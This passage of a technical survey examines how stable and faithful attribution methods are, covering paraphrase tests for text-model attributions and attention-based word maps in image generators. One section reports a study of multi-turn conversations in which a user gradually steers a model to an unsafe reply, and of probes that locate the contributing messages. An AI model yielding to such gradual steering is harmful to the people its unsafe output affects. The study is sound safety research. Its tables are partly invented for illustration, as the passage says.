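If r_AA and r_BB are the average correlations between repeated runs for each wording, and r_AB is the average correlation between wordings, a standard correction for random error is

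$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

When repeat runs correlate at 0.70, the correction raises a correlation of 0.68 between wordings to 0.97, so run-to-run noise accounts for almost all of the disagreement between wordings. It raises a correlation of 0.35 to only 0.50. The correction assumes that errors in different runs are independent, and it is only approximate for rank correlations. If the repeat-run correlation is very low, drawing more samples for each map is better than correcting the result.

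Next, the investigator has the model write several new replies to each prompt and checks whether they differ in the way the target describes. To compute the attributions, the investigator uses the same reply after both prompts, so that both maps explain the same text. If that reply's log-probability falls sharply under the new wording, the output has changed even though the test held the text fixed. A reply written for one prompt favours that prompt, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a reply written for the other.

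If the output is stable and the difference exceeds the noise floor, removal can help to decide between a change in reliance and an error in the map. In the Paris example, suppose that the map for the original prompt marks "French" and the map for the new prompt marks "Paris". Both prompts lead to a French reply with probability 0.90. These invented results show how far the probability falls after each deletion:

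| What happened | Word deleted | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model switched words | "French" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| | "Paris" | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| The model did not switch | "French" | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | "Paris" | 0.03 | 0.04 |

If the model switched from relying on one word to relying on the other when the prompt changed, both maps pass the deletion test. If it did not, the second map marks a word that hardly matters. The investigator needs to delete each word from both prompts, because deleting only the word that each map marks would not show whether the other word had become more or less important. If neither deletion affects the output for the new prompt, either word may be enough on its own, and the investigator should delete both together.

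The removal tests for each wording also need a second intervention operator and a random baseline, as described earlier. With 1,000 altered prompts per LIME map, ten maps for each of two wordings take 20,000 queries before any removal test. An auditor with hundreds of paraphrases could run the full procedure only on the pairs whose maps differ most. For image generators, variation across seeds also adds noise, which a later section covers.

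### Is a stable attribution more faithful?

The case for stability rests on a simple inequality. Suppose that the model's behaviour and its reliance on each word are the same for two wordings, so that one correct set of scores φ* applies to both after matching. Then the errors of the two maps satisfy

$$\lVert\phi_A-\phi^*\rVert+\lVert\phi_B-\phi^*\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert\phi_A-\phi_B\rVert$$

If the two maps differ, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. In the earlier example, the changes added up to 1.08, so at least one map must have a total error of at least 0.54. An investigator can conclude this without knowing the correct scores.

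The inequality does not reveal an error that both maps share, such as the error of the earlier rule that gives 0.60 to any language name. The argument also fails if reliance changed, because a stable map must then be wrong.

An early study, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani et al., 2019), looked for the worst case by using an explanation method's gradients to find small input changes that would disturb its ranking. This requires usable gradients, which rules out methods such as LIME. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi et al., 2021) developed a search for text that works with any method. Starting with the highest-scoring word, the search tries synonyms and keeps the one that changes the attribution most. It continues until it reaches a limit on the number of replacements or the model's score for its answer moves too far. Stability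 is the rank correlation between the original attribution and the most different one found.

They applied it to BERT and an LSTM on three classification datasets. These are the results for telling world news from business news, alongside comprehensiveness:

| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: stability | LSTM: comprehensiveness | LSTM: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.461 | 0.115 | 0.591 | 0.292 |
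| Integrated gradients | 0.284 | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.815 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.251 | 0.843 | 0.061 | 0.812 |
| Occlusion | 0.233 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.753 |
| Input times gradient | 0.081 | 0.390 | 0.345 | 0.773 |
| Random scores | 0.039 | −0.392 | 0.062 | −0.378 |

For BERT, LIME was the best method at finding influential words, but only random scores gave a less stable ranking. For the LSTM, the length of the gradient was about as stable as integrated gradients, yet removing the words it ranked highest had no more effect than removing random ones. The gradient scores may depend on something that stays the same when a synonym replaces a word, such as the word's position. Kamp and colleagues found a strong position bias in plain gradients for other models.

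Some of LIME's instability is probably estimation noise. Two unrelated random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but random scores reach −0.39 here because the search keeps the most different map. Unless LIME reuses the same random draws, each new synonym gives the search another chance to find an unusual sample. A baseline of repeated runs on the unchanged prompt would have measured this noise.

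Yin and colleagues limit how far the model's score may move, so large changes in output can't explain the results, but they acknowledge that low stability may come from either the model or the attribution method. The worst case is still the right one to examine if someone could choose the wording to make an explanation look harmless. Ordinary users don't search for damaging synonyms, so the average over typical paraphrases is more informative for them. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) takes that simpler approach with three BERT-family classifiers. Its stability score was 9% to 23% lower for paraphrased texts in all 12 comparisons, and the paper reports lower stability even where the predicted label stayed the same.

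An attribution can correctly change even when the output stays the same. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in French and a new version repeats the request. Leave-one-out gives "French" a high score in the first prompt but gives both requests zero in the second, because the model no longer depends on either one alone. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions only when the output is unchanged and treats any difference as instability of the explanation, which would include this one.

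RISE scores each part of a prompt by the information it adds about the output once the other parts are known, so exact duplicates score zero. This contradicts a theoretical claim in the paper that introduces RISE, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged.

In tests with GPT-2 on 20 question-answering examples, RISE had a rank stability of 0.31, compared with 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for perturbation. Sengupta and colleagues argue that RISE's low stability is a strength, because RISE deliberately moves credit away from repeated text, while a method with stable scores may just be splitting credit among the copies. On their measure of such splitting, RISE scored 0.50, better than perturbation at 0.73 but worse than attention at 0.29, which only partly supports their argument. In a second test, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results. The argument that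 stability can mislead is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that RISE solves the problem.

A certificate guarantees a property within stated limits. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that certifies "soft stability" for any attribution method from a modest number of samples. Soft stability is the chance that a prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the explanation marks. This is closer to sufficiency than to stability under paraphrase, so the certificate does not replace searching for paraphrases that change the explanation. A rationale could have an excellent certificate for one wording and consist of entirely different words for the next.

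### Paraphrased conversations with unsafe replies

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, September 2026) measured how paraphrasing affects attributions that people might use in a safety investigation. The study examined conversations in which a user gradually leads a model to an unsafe reply. Each message may look harmless alone, so an investigator wants to know which earlier messages, and which words in them, contributed to the failure. The researchers built a dataset of 4,167 conversations, most of them synthetic, and trained a model called MTAG-Probe to mark those messages and words.

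They established the evidence by changing the conversation and running it again. Software selected user messages near the first unsafe reply, along with earlier ones that might have contributed. It replaced a whole message with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the discussion, or replaced a shorter passage with a phrase like "the general topic being discussed". The other user messages stayed the same while the target model wrote its replies again. A judge model then scored how unsafe the result was:

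$$\Delta=\text{unsafe score before}-\text{unsafe score after}$$

The researchers counted a fall in the score of at least 0.40 as strong evidence and a fall from 0.25 to 0.40 as weak evidence. Harmless control passages had to change the score by less than 0.15 in either direction. The researchers used deterministic generation and discarded any trial in which rerunning the original conversation did not reproduce it exactly, so random variation between runs should not have produced the labels.

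These labels are much closer to a known cause than words that people find suspicious. However, replacing one message at a time can miss two messages that are each enough to cause the failure, and the judge can be wrong about what is unsafe. Two people independently judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 84.2% of the test conversations with strong evidence. Both did so in only 41.9% of the test conversations where language models had confirmed the unsafe outcome but no passage had passed the replacement test.

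MTAG-Probe gives separate scores to messages and to the tokens within them. The study summarises its accuracy with F1, which combines precision P, the share of marked items that are labelled as evidence, with recall R, the share of labelled items that it marks:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On 250 conversations, the probe had a precision of 56.2% and a recall of 73.3% for messages, giving an F1 of 63.6. Asking the target model to identify the evidence in its own failure gave an F1 of 35.6, and asking the judge model gave 39.5. Deletion tests also supported the probe's choices. Deleting the 15% of user words that it scored highest made 84.3% of the unsafe final replies safe when the models regenerated them, compared with 49.5% when the same number of random words were deleted.

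For the paraphrase test, the researchers reworded every user message separately but kept the assistant's replies and the original evidence labels. These are the results on the full set of labelled test conversations:

| | Original | Paraphrased | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for messages (turns) | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| F1 for passages (spans) | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |
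| Conversations without labelled evidence in which the probe marked a message | 26.6% | 27.0% | +0.4 (−5.0 to 5.2) |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that choosing the right messages is more sensitive to wording than finding the right words inside them. The large fall for messages reflects changes in how they rank as well as scores crossing the cut-off for marking a message. The average rank correlation between a conversation's message scores before and after paraphrase was only 0.419. Message choice also accounts for most of the probe's success in a related removal test. Deleting the probe's top-ranked words changed its own classification from unsafe to safe in 48.4% of conversations, while deleting randomly placed words from the messages it had selected did so in 44.0%.

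The apparent stability for passages is harder to interpret. In a closely related comparison, 82.4% of the characters with usable labels were evidence, so a program that marked all the characters with usable labels as evidence would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 90. If the proportion was similar in the paraphrase test, the F1 scores of 91.4 and 88.0 are both near a score that requires no ability to find evidence, and F1 could have changed little even if accuracy fell.

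The study also does not establish why the message scores moved. Random draws are an unlikely cause, since a trained network normally gives the same scores for the same text. The visible outcome did not change either, because the researchers kept the old replies. But they did not run the paraphrased messages through the target model, which might have refused one of them or relied on a different message. The old labels would then be wrong for the new wording, and some of the probe's apparent mistakes would be correct. Repeating the neutral replacements on the paraphrased conversations would show how much of the 15-point fall comes from the probe and how much from labels that no longer apply.

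## Word-to-region maps in image generators

Users of image generators often want to know which part of the picture a word is responsible for. The usual method is to draw a separate heat map over the picture for each word in the prompt. For "a cat and a frog", the map for "cat" should be darkest over the cat. Most of these maps come from attention weights, so the first section's objection that a weight is only half of a contribution also applies to them.

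### From attention weights to a heat map

In older diffusion models, the network that removes the noise is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Its cross-attention layers work at several grid sizes and use the attention formula from the first section. The query q_p now comes from position p in the grid and the keys k_i from the prompt's tokens, so the weight of token i at that position is

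$$F_{p,i}=\frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

For example, if "cat", "and" and "frog" are the only tokens and their scaled products q_p·k_i/√d are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for "cat" at every position form a small map of that word.

A single picture yields a great many of these small maps, because the network runs at every denoising step and has several attention layers, each with several heads. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them into one map per word for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), has four steps:

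1. Collect the word's weights from all heads, layers and denoising steps.
2. Enlarge each small map to the size of the picture, interpolating smoothly between grid positions.
3. Add up the enlarged maps to get a total D_i at every pixel.
4. If a definite region is needed, keep the pixels where D_i is at least a fraction τ of its highest value.

In symbols, with t for the denoising step, ℓ for the layer, h for the head and a tilde for an enlarged map:

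$$D_i[x,y]=\sum_{t,\ell,h}\tilde F_i^{(t,\ell,h)}[x,y],\qquad \text{region}_i=\{(x,y): D_i[x,y]\ge\tau\max D_i\}$$

Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because the alternatives were impractical. Computing gradients would require a backward pass for every pixel at every step, and in pilot experiments even small perturbations led to very different pictures.

The last step gives every word a region, however little attention the word received. Suppose that four pixels have totals of 80, 50, 30 and 10 for "cat" and 1, 3, 5 and 8 for "frog". With τ = 0.4, the region for "cat" is the first two pixels and the region for "frog" is the last two. The two regions look equally definite, although "cat" received more attention than "frog" at every pixel. Rescaling each map to its own maximum before colouring it has the same effect. Tang and colleagues warn that, in their own pictures, the map for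 a comma is easy to see although its actual values are weak.

### Overlap with objects, and human ratings

To test DAAM on nouns, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from captions in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and 100 more from captions in which they had randomly swapped the nouns. Two people outlined the objects that the nouns named. The score is the average intersection over union between each outline and the region from the word's map, here as a percentage:

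| Method | Ordinary captions, 80 COCO categories | Ordinary captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 COCO categories | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

STEGO separates objects without training on human-drawn outlines. CLIPSeg and Mask2Former were trained on them, and Mask2Former is limited to the 80 categories. DAAM does well for a method not trained to find objects, and swapping the nouns lowers its score only slightly. However, the test includes only objects that appeared in the picture, so it doesn't show what the map looks like when the generator leaves one out.

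Verbs and adjectives often describe things with no clear outline in an image, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the maps reflected the words. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three people rated each map on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". After they removed words that any rater found too abstract, such as "the", six parts of speech had enough ratings. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", while numerals and adverbs averaged closer to "fair". The raters did not see maps that belonged to other words, which would have been a useful control. A map for "running" that covers the runner would probably also get a good rating as the map for "quickly". Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the ratings as evidence of plausibility.

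High overlap shows that a map covers the object, but not that the word caused it. If a generator draws a sink whenever the prompt mentions a kitchen, the map for "sink" in "a kitchen with a sink" can match the sink perfectly even though deleting the word would change nothing. A word can also affect parts of the picture outside the object it describes. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. Replacing "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" changed the shed as well, so the map correctly included it. But Tang and colleagues had kept the attention weights from the "rusty" prompt for all three pictures, so the differences between the sheds must have come from the value vectors, which DAAM doesn't use.

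DAAM is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, although researchers still use it to study U-Net models. Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and Qwen-Image are transformers, so they need different maps.

### The missing frog

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out something the prompt asks for. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) show an example where the prompt includes a cat and a frog but only the cat appears in the picture. The attention map for "cat" covers the cat, but the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant parts of the picture. They conclude that attention maps are misleading as explanations in such cases.

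The frog map clearly doesn't show where the frog is, but it may still accurately record where the weights were highest. The word may also have affected those places, since Chefer and colleagues found that a strongly highlighted patch can come from a fragment of the subject, such as a silhouette resembling part of an animal's body. Testing the word's influence would require removing "frog" and seeing whether the highlighted parts change.

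Chefer and colleagues propose to repair the omission while the model is generating the picture. Their procedure averages the attention weights on a 16-by-16 grid and excludes a special token that marks the start of the text, because Stable Diffusion consistently gives that token a lot of attention. If A_{p,s} is the smoothed weight at position p for a subject s, such as the cat or the frog, the procedure computes

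$$\mathcal L=\max_s\Big(1-\max_p A_{p,s}\Big)$$

This number is high when at least one subject has no position that attends to it strongly. During the first 25 of 50 steps, the procedure adjusts the unfinished picture to lower the number. By the twentieth step, every subject should have a peak weight of at least 0.8. In a study with 65 people, 77% to 91% of choices favoured the repaired pictures over those from three alternatives, including the unmodified model.

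After the repair, both animals appear and each map covers the right animal. This evidence is too weak to support Chefer and colleagues' claim that the maps "can now be considered a faithful explanation". The new maps belong to a new picture, so they don't explain why the original had no frog. The repair also forces each subject's attention to have a strong peak, so a strong peak for "frog" is not independent evidence that the map is reliable. The only remaining evidence is that the peak coincides with the frog, which is again overlap with an object.

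The repair suggests that attention matters, since increasing it made missing subjects appear. But the repair changes the unfinished picture, which affects everything the network computes afterwards, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights.

### Joint attention in transformer-based generators

In a U-Net, the picture draws on the text, but the text vectors stay the same from layer to layer. Many newer generators are multimodal diffusion transformers, which put the text tokens and image positions into one sequence and let each of them attend to all the others. With subscripts I for image and T for text, each attention head computes

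$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_I;Q_T]\,[K_I;K_T]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The attention matrix has four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports a sequence of 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens for a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3. If an image position spread its attention evenly across that sequence, only 7.5% would go to text.

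This design makes a word's map harder to define. Researchers can use the attention weights from image positions to the word or from the word to image positions, and the two can differ. The vector for "frog" also changes at every layer as it takes in information from the picture and from other words, so attention to it in a late layer is not attention to the word alone. Older models have a milder version of this problem. Chefer and colleagues note that in "a blue cat", the text encoder passes information from "blue" to "cat" before the U-Net receives the prompt.

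Some attention also goes to tokens that the user never wrote. *Seg4Diff* (2025) finds that in Stable Diffusion 3, padding tokens, which only fill the unused part of the prompt, divide the picture into meaningful regions when there is no real prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the attention that image positions give to fixed template tokens after the prompt with the attention they give to the prompt's meaningful words. Maps of the user's words alone leave out any influence that passes through padding or template tokens.

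Word-to-region maps also depend on the layer they come from. *Seg4Diff* finds that only a few layers match words to coherent regions, most clearly the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3, while others mainly reflect position. Blurring the image-to-text weights in the well-matched layers made pictures fit their prompts less well. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness than overlap is, though the paper presents it through example pictures.

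### Maps for words outside the prompt

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, draw maps for any word the user chooses, including words that are not in the prompt. The chosen words, which they call concepts, pass through the same layers of Flux as the prompt does. They attend to the picture and to each other, but the picture and the prompt do not attend to them, so adding a concept never changes the picture. The map compares the outputs of the attention layer at each image position, o_x, with the outputs for the concepts, o_c:

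$$\phi=\mathrm{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^\top)$$

The final map averages the results over the last 10 of 18 layers. The outputs include the value vectors, so the method uses information that attention weights leave out.

Helbling and colleagues tested it on photographs with known outlines. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through the network and computed the intersection over union, again as a percentage:

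| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one kind of object | PascalVOC, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention on Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights from Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights from DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |

ConceptAttention is the best of these methods at finding objects, and it scores far higher than the attention weights from the same network. DINO, an image network whose map does not depend on any word, comes within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation and beats DAAM on both single-object tests. These tests are limited because a program can score well on a picture with one main object by finding whatever stands out. Pictures with several kinds of object are harder because each word needs a different region, and DAAM's score on them falls to 11.

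These scores cannot measure what a prompt word caused, because the photographs were not generated from prompts. Helbling and colleagues also designed the concepts to have no effect on generated images. If the prompt is "a knight in a cave" and the generator adds a dragon, the map for "dragon" may outline it very well, but something else must have caused it, perhaps the word "knight". ConceptAttention is therefore good evidence of what the network represents at each position, but only indirect evidence of why.

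### Maps at individual steps

If omitted objects leave recognisable traces in the maps, the maps could at least serve as a warning. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) examined Flux maps from the fifth of 25 steps. When prompted for a woman carrying bananas on her hat, Flux drew everything in the prompt, and the maps for the objects were sharp. When prompted for a child surrounded by building blocks, Flux left out the blocks, and the map for those words was diffuse. A map spread thinly over the whole picture is easier to recognise as a failure than the frog map, which highlighted the wrong places.

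Cui and colleagues then trained a small network to predict a picture's quality from its early maps. The measure of quality was ImageReward, a model that estimates which pictures people will prefer. They trained on 15,000 prompts and tested on 5,000 others, with these rank correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Step of 25 | Stable Diffusion XL | Flux | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
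| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The early maps clearly contain useful information, but some of it may be more about the prompt than the picture. A prompt with six unusual objects is likely to give both scattered maps and a poor picture, whatever the seed. Choosing among seeds for the same prompt removes this effect. When Cui and colleagues used the predictions to pick one of ten seeds instead of choosing at random, the average ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82 for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for Flux. The predictions are for the whole picture, so they don't identify which word failed. The correlation also doesn't show whether diffuse attention causes omissions or merely accompanies them.

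DAAM adds up all the steps and so hides when a word's map took shape. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, published in July, keep the steps apart. They applied DAAM to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 prompts, 16 seeds and 30 steps. To measure how concentrated a map is, they rescale it so that its values p_i add up to one and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

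On a grid of 64 positions, a completely even map has an entropy of 4.16, and a map spread evenly over just four positions has 1.39. Entropy doesn't measure location, so a map spread evenly over the wrong four positions also has 1.39. Xiao and Legrady therefore display the maps next to the curve, along with the overlap and difference between the maps of two words.

Attention was generally broad in the early steps and changed a lot from step to step, then changed little in the late ones. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map for "apple" concentrated on the fruit, while the map for "table" spread over the surface beneath it. Words for an object and its colour tended to share a region. The software divides each run into four phases, but Xiao and Legrady chose that number for the display and don't claim that the model has four natural stages.

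Eight people tried the software and mostly rated it useful, but the sample is too small to say much about whether it improves understanding. Xiao and Legrady worried that users would take the maps as proof of causation, so their instructions described the maps as summaries of attention. They also declined to extend their findings to Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.

### Image editors and generators that work token by token

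When an image editor follows written instructions, anything in its output may come from the reference image as well as the prompt. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how transformer-based editors place the tokens of the reference image, the prompt and the output in one sequence. The paper sums the attention between these three groups and tracks it across layers and steps for ten prompts. This measures how much the output draws on the text as a whole, but not on each word.

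Overlap between a word's map and the object it names would be an especially poor test for image-editing models. If the instruction is "make the car red", the map for "car" may outline the car exactly, but the car was already in the source image, so the match doesn't show what the word changed. It is better to compare the maps with the difference between source and output. The map for "red" should then cover the parts whose colour changed, including any reflection of the car in a window.

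Other generators produce an image one token at a time, as a language model produces text. The weights that each image token gives to a prompt word can be arranged into a map, but later image tokens also attend to earlier ones. If "frog" strongly affects the first few tokens of the frog, the rest may depend mainly on those tokens, and the map will understate the word's influence. CAGE was designed to handle the same problem with intermediate sentences.

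### Information that two words share

A separate map for each word cannot show whether two words contribute the same thing or work only in combination. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, address this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 without using attention weights. They start from how much a piece of text y raises the probability of what the picture x contains at one position:

$$i(y;x)=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\int\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y)\rVert^2\,d\alpha$$

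Here x_α is the picture with noise at level α, and the two terms inside the bars are the network's predictions of that noise without and with the text. If the text doesn't change the predictions at some position, it provides no information there. The formula assumes that the network predicts noise as well as possible, which is only approximately true.

For two words, they divide the information into four parts:

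$$i(y_1,y_2;x)=r+u_1+u_2+s$$

Redundancy r is what the words share, u_1 and u_2 are what each provides alone, and synergy s is what only the combination provides. Since u_1 = i(y_1;x) − r and u_2 = i(y_2;x) − r, it follows that

$$s-r=i(y_1,y_2;x)-i(y_1;x)-i(y_2;x)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the interaction score in the rain example. An interaction near zero can therefore occur when large amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out.

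Zawar and colleagues applied this to several kinds of word pair, mostly reporting the results as example pictures:

- With homonyms, "baseball" and "bat" had high synergy when the model drew sports equipment. When a prompt about a coworker who was a "mole" produced the animal, the synergy between the two words was low.
- With synonyms, redundancy for "bed" and "mattress" was high over the bed.
- With similar but distinct things, the model sometimes drew a mixture, as for "cat" and "elephant", and redundancy was high where it had blended their features.

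DAAM maps also respond to the third kind of pair. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts naming two objects. Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures when they were of the same kind, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and in 61% otherwise. The two words' maps overlapped by an average of 46.7% for the similar pairs and 22.9% for the others.

The numerical results in *DiffusionPID* concern stereotypes. Zawar and colleagues paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and measured the redundancy between the occupation and the gender word, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Doctor" scored 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "babysitter" scored 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". They interpret this as gender bias in the model. Many of the differences match familiar stereotypes, but each score comes from one picture with a fixed seed, and the prompts already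 specified the gender. Counting men and women in pictures generated from "doctor" alone would test for this bias more directly.

The definition of redundancy is a further reason for caution. It uses the improbability of each word, h_i = −log p(y_i), which comes from the language model BERT:

$$r=\min(h_1,h_2)-\min\big(h_1-i(y_1;x),\ h_2-i(y_2;x)\big)$$

If the two words are equally probable, the redundancy equals the larger of i(y_1;x) and i(y_2;x). Suppose that at some position "cat" provides 2 units of information and "elephant" provides none. The redundancy is 2, although the words share no information there, and the unique information for "elephant" is −2. So high redundancy doesn't prove that both words contributed. Differences between "male" and "female" could also come partly from the probabilities BERT assigns to them.

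The study's most direct challenge to word maps comes from deleting words from the prompt. In a picture of a laptop and a mouse, the DAAM map for "mouse" was strong, which suggests that the word mattered. But redundancy was high over the mouse, the unique information for "mouse" was low, and deleting the word barely changed the picture. Deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. A picture of a giraffe and a cow gave a similar result. These are selected examples, and Zawar and colleagues made the edited pictures by adding noise to the original and removing it under the shorter prompt. The mouse may have stayed in the picture because traces of it remained under the noise, so generating a new picture from the original seed would be a cleaner test.

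## Changing the prompt of an image generator

Suppose an investigator deletes "mouse" from the prompt for a laptop and a mouse and generates a new picture from the same seed. If the software adds no other randomness, any difference between the pictures comes from the deletion. The investigator still has to decide how to measure that difference and work out what the deletion removed.

### Measuring the difference between two pictures

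The average difference between corresponding pixels responds to every change, including unimportant ones. Suppose a frog's hat covers 5% of a picture and changes from red (200, 0, 0) to green (0, 200, 0), on a colour scale of 0 to 255. The average change over the picture is 6.7. If the hat stays red but the whole picture becomes 10 units brighter, the average change is 10. Moving the frog slightly could produce a larger average change than either.

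Most such shifts barely change the distance between pictures in an embedding space. A network turns each picture into a vector, and pictures with similar content get similar vectors. CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, can also compare a picture with the text of its prompt, which gives the CLIP score. But a single number for a whole picture may barely reflect a small hat, and it doesn't show what changed. Several versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP's text encoder, so the measure may have the same weaknesses as the generator.

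An investigator can instead ask a model that reads both pictures and text whether the picture contains a red hat. The answer is close to what a user wants to know, but it misses any change the question doesn't cover, such as a change in the frog's pose. A yes-or-no answer also hides partial effects, and the judge model makes mistakes.

All three measures need a control edit, because even deleting "a" might rearrange the scene. Deleting "mouse" is informative only if it changes the picture more than a harmless edit of similar size does.

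### Where the text encoder puts a word's meaning

The text encoder mixes information between tokens before the image model receives their vectors. In the text encoders of CLIP and Gemma (a family of language models), each token receives information only from earlier tokens. In T5, the main text encoder of Flux, each token receives information from both earlier and later tokens.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested what individual vectors contain by keeping some of them and blanking the rest. If S is the set of positions to keep, the image model receives

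$$\tilde t_i=\begin{cases}h_i & i\in S\\ p_i & i\notin S\end{cases}$$

Here h_i is the vector at position i after encoding the full prompt, and p_i is the vector at that position after encoding only padding. The experiment used 1,053 prompts with five seeds each. A judge model checked whether the pictures showed the item, which was a word or a fixed phrase such as "hot air balloon".

With the fast version of Flux, 89% of items had at least one vector that could produce the item by itself. For "pelican", which the encoder splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", only the vector at "lic" was enough. Kaplan and colleagues then blanked all the vectors that could not produce their item alone. Across 339 prompts, the share of pictures that matched the prompt rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. Their percentages imply that 14 of 56 failures became successes and two of 283 successes became failures. Any harmless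 change might turn some failures into successes, so the improvement is less certain than the finding that these vectors are mostly unnecessary.

They also tested whether one item's vectors carry information about another item. They counted "table" as influencing "pool" if the vectors for "pool" produced a table when the encoder processed the whole prompt, but not when it processed "pool" alone. Such influence appeared in 10.7% of 15,950 pairs for Flux and in 17.5% for SANA, a generator that uses Gemma. In Flux, the vector at "dog" in "a green dog" carried no information about the color, but in SANA, the vector at "hat" in "a black baseball hat" carried information from the words before it. The judge agreed with people on 81% of the sampled cases of this kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

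Replacing a vector gives stronger evidence that this mixing affects the final picture. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", Flux drew a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues encoded "standing zebra" separately and put those vectors into the full prompt, and Flux then drew the animal. On 110 ambiguous prompts chosen because generators misread them, the replacement reduced misreadings from 94% to 14% for the fast version of Flux and from 79% to 20% for the slower one. All the other vectors stayed the same, so the error must have been largely in the ones they replaced.

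### A frog wearing a red hat

The encoder's mixing means that deleting a word and blanking its vector are different interventions. Take the prompt "a frog wearing a red hat", and let the target be the share of pictures, over many seeds, that show a red hat. Suppose the encoder copies the colour into the vector at "hat". These invented results show what could happen:

| Change | Share with a red hat | Fall |
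|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| Delete "red" before encoding | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Blank the vector at "red" after encoding | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Replace "hat" with "scarf" before encoding | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Blank the vector at "hat" after encoding | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Deleting the word "red" from the prompt gives it a score of 0.80, while blanking its vector gives it 0.05. Both scores are correct. A user who wants a different colour needs the higher score, because changing "red" will change the hat's colour. The lower score shows that the image model can get the colour from another position, which is what someone studying the model needs to know.

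The two routes for the colour can be separated by encoding "a frog wearing a hat" and using its "hat" vector in the original prompt:

| | "Hat" encoded with "red" | "Hat" encoded without "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at "red" kept | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Vector at "red" blanked | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Blocking either route alone lowers the share by at most 0.10, while blocking both lowers it by 0.80. The two-word prompts had the same redundancy problem, but here the user wrote "red" only once and the encoder copied the colour into the vector at "hat". If that vector had carried no colour information, as was the case for "dog" in Flux, blanking the vector at "red" would have had nearly the same effect as deleting the word.

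A word-to-region map for "red" is computed from the vector at "red". If that vector is nearly redundant, the map can be faithful to the image model and still give little information about how deleting the word would change the image. Anyone who runs a removal test on such a map therefore has to state whether they removed the word or its vector.

### End tokens and padding

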